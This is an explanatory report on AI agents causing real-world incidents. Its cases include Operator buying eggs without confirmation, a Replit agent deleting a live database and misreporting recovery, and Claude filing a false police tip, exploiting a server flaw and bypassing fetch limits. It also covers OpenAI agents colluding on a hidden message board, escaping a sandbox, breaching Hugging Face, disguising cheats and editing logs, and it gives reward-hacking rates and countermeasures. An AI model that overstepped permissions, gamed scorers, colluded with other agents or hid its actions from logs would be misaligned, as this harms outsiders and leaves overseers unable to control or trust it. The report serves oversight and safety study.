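In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen without asking him, for $31.43 including delivery and other charges. OpenAI had designed it to request confirmation before any purchase, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. The loss was small, but an agent that buys an item when asked only to find it could do the same with something more expensive, such as a flight.

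In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them.

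Lemkin's agent violated an explicit restriction, so the case could also belong in the next group, but it fits better here because deleting the data did nothing to advance the task. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has access to the real one.

The false police tip is a third case. Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip Claude submitted, which said it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near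 the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude's instructions ruled out buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving personal details and making destructive submissions. The instructions did not mention forms in general, so the model broke no explicit rule.

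Anthropic's tests also produced 20 applications for US visas on the State Department's website, 19 of them in August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them when the problem became known.

### Pursuing a task past a restriction

The police tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In most of the others, Claude worked around an obstacle to its goal. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that in these cases Claude ran commands on a university's server by exploiting a software flaw, queried a state agency's database without paying the fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own page-fetching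 tool.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and has notified the government agencies involved. It kept most of the affected organisations anonymous, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that description. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works.

The company calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The term describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain where it came from. It also doesn't fit the police tip, because nothing was blocking Claude there.

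In four earlier and more serious incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. All four exercises came from the same outside partner.

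The false briefing can be only part of the reason Claude attacked real systems, even if it led Claude to believe they were simulated. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of causing harm. Anthropic believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The severity of the October cases is consistent with this, but they do show Claude crossing boundaries in much less hostile tasks.

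The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately provided internet access in a test where Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests.

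### Gaming an evaluation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). In each ExploitGym task, an agent must attack a test program and capture a hidden string, or "flag", as proof of success.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents were doing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July.

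Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, traces the events to an agent that decided its task had no legitimate solution. It set up an unauthorised message board, and more than 50 other agents posted there within hours. They soon found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they spent days trying to make their cheats look legitimate. About 1,200 agents used the board that week, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of them obtained data or tried to get deeper access.

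This is close to the behaviour that Nakano and colleagues had warned about, in which WebGPT might alter Wikipedia to satisfy the people judging its sources. These agents tried to alter programs and records to satisfy a scorer. It is unclear whether training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, but the investigation did not cover that period.

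Accounts of the motive also differ. According to early reports, such as one by The Decoder, OpenAI's agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. The investigators found that some agents were looking for solutions, but more were trying to learn how the scorer worked. They inferred this from the agents' written reasoning, which may omit or misstate the reasons for a decision. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the breach, the quality of the safeguards and the planned remedies. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents cooperated, but Hugging Face's users cannot learn from it how much harm the attack did.

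The transcripts also cannot show whether agents cheated because they saw others do it or were all inclined to cheat anyway. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did the same. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

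Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A developer who catches an agent cheating should therefore also remove its work from anywhere other agents can read it.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

Someone who wants to know how often agents misbehave cannot find out by counting incidents. If agents complete N runs and a share p of them go wrong, the public learns of roughly

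N × p × d × s

cases, where d is the share of failures that somebody detects and s is the share of those that the company discloses. Companies rarely publish N, and nobody knows d.

Suppose two companies each complete a million runs. The first has a failure in one run out of 10,000, and finds and discloses half of its failures. The second fails twice as often but finds and discloses only a tenth. The first would report 50 incidents and the second 20, so the more reliable company, which also looked harder, would appear to be worse. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so its four categories can't be used to work out how often incidents happen.

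The website Reward Hacking in the Wild, described in *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, classified by a language model and not independently verified. About 17% involve destructive actions and 6% involve gaming a measure of success. The difference probably reflects what users notice at least as much as what agents do, since users are likely to spot a missing folder but may not notice for months that an agent has weakened a test. The site rates 3.4% of the reports as severe, but this does not measure how often agent sessions go badly wrong, because people seldom report sessions that went well.

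Even when a company publishes a total, the incident rate depends on which transcripts it counts. Anthropic first found three serious incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs, but missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is a tiny fraction partly because most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could have reached an outside system.

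### Measurements with a denominator

Controlled tests avoid these problems because the experimenters count every run. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

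Cheating rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% of tasks for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also varied widely among models from the same developer. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%.

OpenAI's excellent result is consistent with the Hugging Face break-in. An unreleased model, which the investigators describe as highly persistent, was responsible for most of that attack while working on hacking tasks alongside hundreds of other agents. A low score on Gray Swan's scenarios does not guarantee a similar result for a different model or setting.

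Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. When the models had no instruction against cheating, they cheated in 37.1% of their apparent successes, for example by looking up a published solution. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An earlier audit of similar tasks had found cheating in just 3.4% of successful runs, so the reported rate depends heavily on the models tested and how closely auditors examine the runs.

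*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a much lower figure from the company's monitoring. The model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. But an agent may need hundreds of responses for one task. If it writes 200 and each has an independent 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, it will do so at least once in about 2% of tasks.

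| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and Faisal | Runs with cheating on ordinary tasks, by model | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| Kouremetis | Cheating on hacking tasks, with no instruction against it | 33.0% |
| Anthropic, on AISI's test | Runs of one hacking task that affected outsiders | 20.9% |
| *Reckless Agentic Behavior* | Responses that circumvented a restriction | Under 0.01% |
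| Fortune, on Anthropic's first search | Evaluation runs with a serious break-in | 0.002% |

These figures differ by a factor of up to about 30,000, mostly because they measure different things. AISI's figure is the easiest to misread because it covers one model, with its safeguards off, on one task. It also comes from only 43 runs, so the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. Gray Swan's scenarios are the closest match for a company choosing an agent for office work, but Gray Swan designed them to give agents an opportunity to cheat, which many real tasks don't.

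*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and included 20 detailed case studies. It found that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Respondents named reliability as their biggest challenge. Short runs make sense because errors accumulate with every step. The survey covers teams' practices, so it does not provide a failure rate. It also describes agents from 2025, and newer ones can work for much longer.

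### Limiting what an agent can do

Instructions reduce misbehaviour but do not eliminate it. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat, listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

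Permissions are more dependable than instructions because they do not rely on the model's judgement, so Replit's separation of databases is a better remedy than a firmer warning. It also helps to list what an agent may do instead of what it may not. The instructions behind the police tip banned several kinds of action but did not mention forms. WebGPT's browser had only a few commands, and submitting a form was not among them. Even a short list can have gaps, as Claude's use of link shorteners shows.

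Asking the user for confirmation is useful for actions that an agent must sometimes take but that are hard to undo. The best evidence is still OpenAI's test, in which its confirmation policy prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions. But the agent may fail to ask, as Operator did when it bought eggs. Payment software that blocks any order the user hasn't approved would not depend on the agent asking.

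Asking about everything is a poor solution, because people stop reading the requests. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the chance that the user notices, and c the cost of interrupting the user. A request for confirmation is worthwhile if:

p × r × L > c

Suppose 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, the user catches 80% of those when asked, and each interruption costs 50 cents of the user's time. Asking is then worthwhile only if a wrong action would cost more than $62.50, so the agent should ask before deleting a customer database but not before renaming a file. If the agent asks so often that the user catches only 10% of errors, the threshold rises to $500. Unclear requests justify more questions because the agent is more likely to get them wrong.

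Isolated test environments protect outsiders while developers find out what an agent does. In 2026, they failed in two ways. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. The second kind of failure is easier to prevent because testers can check for internet access before each test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further layer of protection, a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave the test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. It then blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says that its new tooling blocked every case in the October report. This is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases when it ran the check, so the result is weak evidence of how the tooling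 would handle a new kind of workaround.

Investigators can use logs to find out what happened, provided that the agent cannot change them. Some of OpenAI's agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while another ran. The investigators found this in more than 7% of the transcripts they had, although all the examples they saw were obvious trial runs. The agents also edited some activity logs, but the investigators saw no successful change to the source of the transcripts, which is why they could reconstruct so much of what happened.

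Someone also has to read the logs. The police tip was in Anthropic's records from July, but the police did not hear about it until October. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, including how training led to the behaviour. It would prefer independent researchers to lead or review the investigations.
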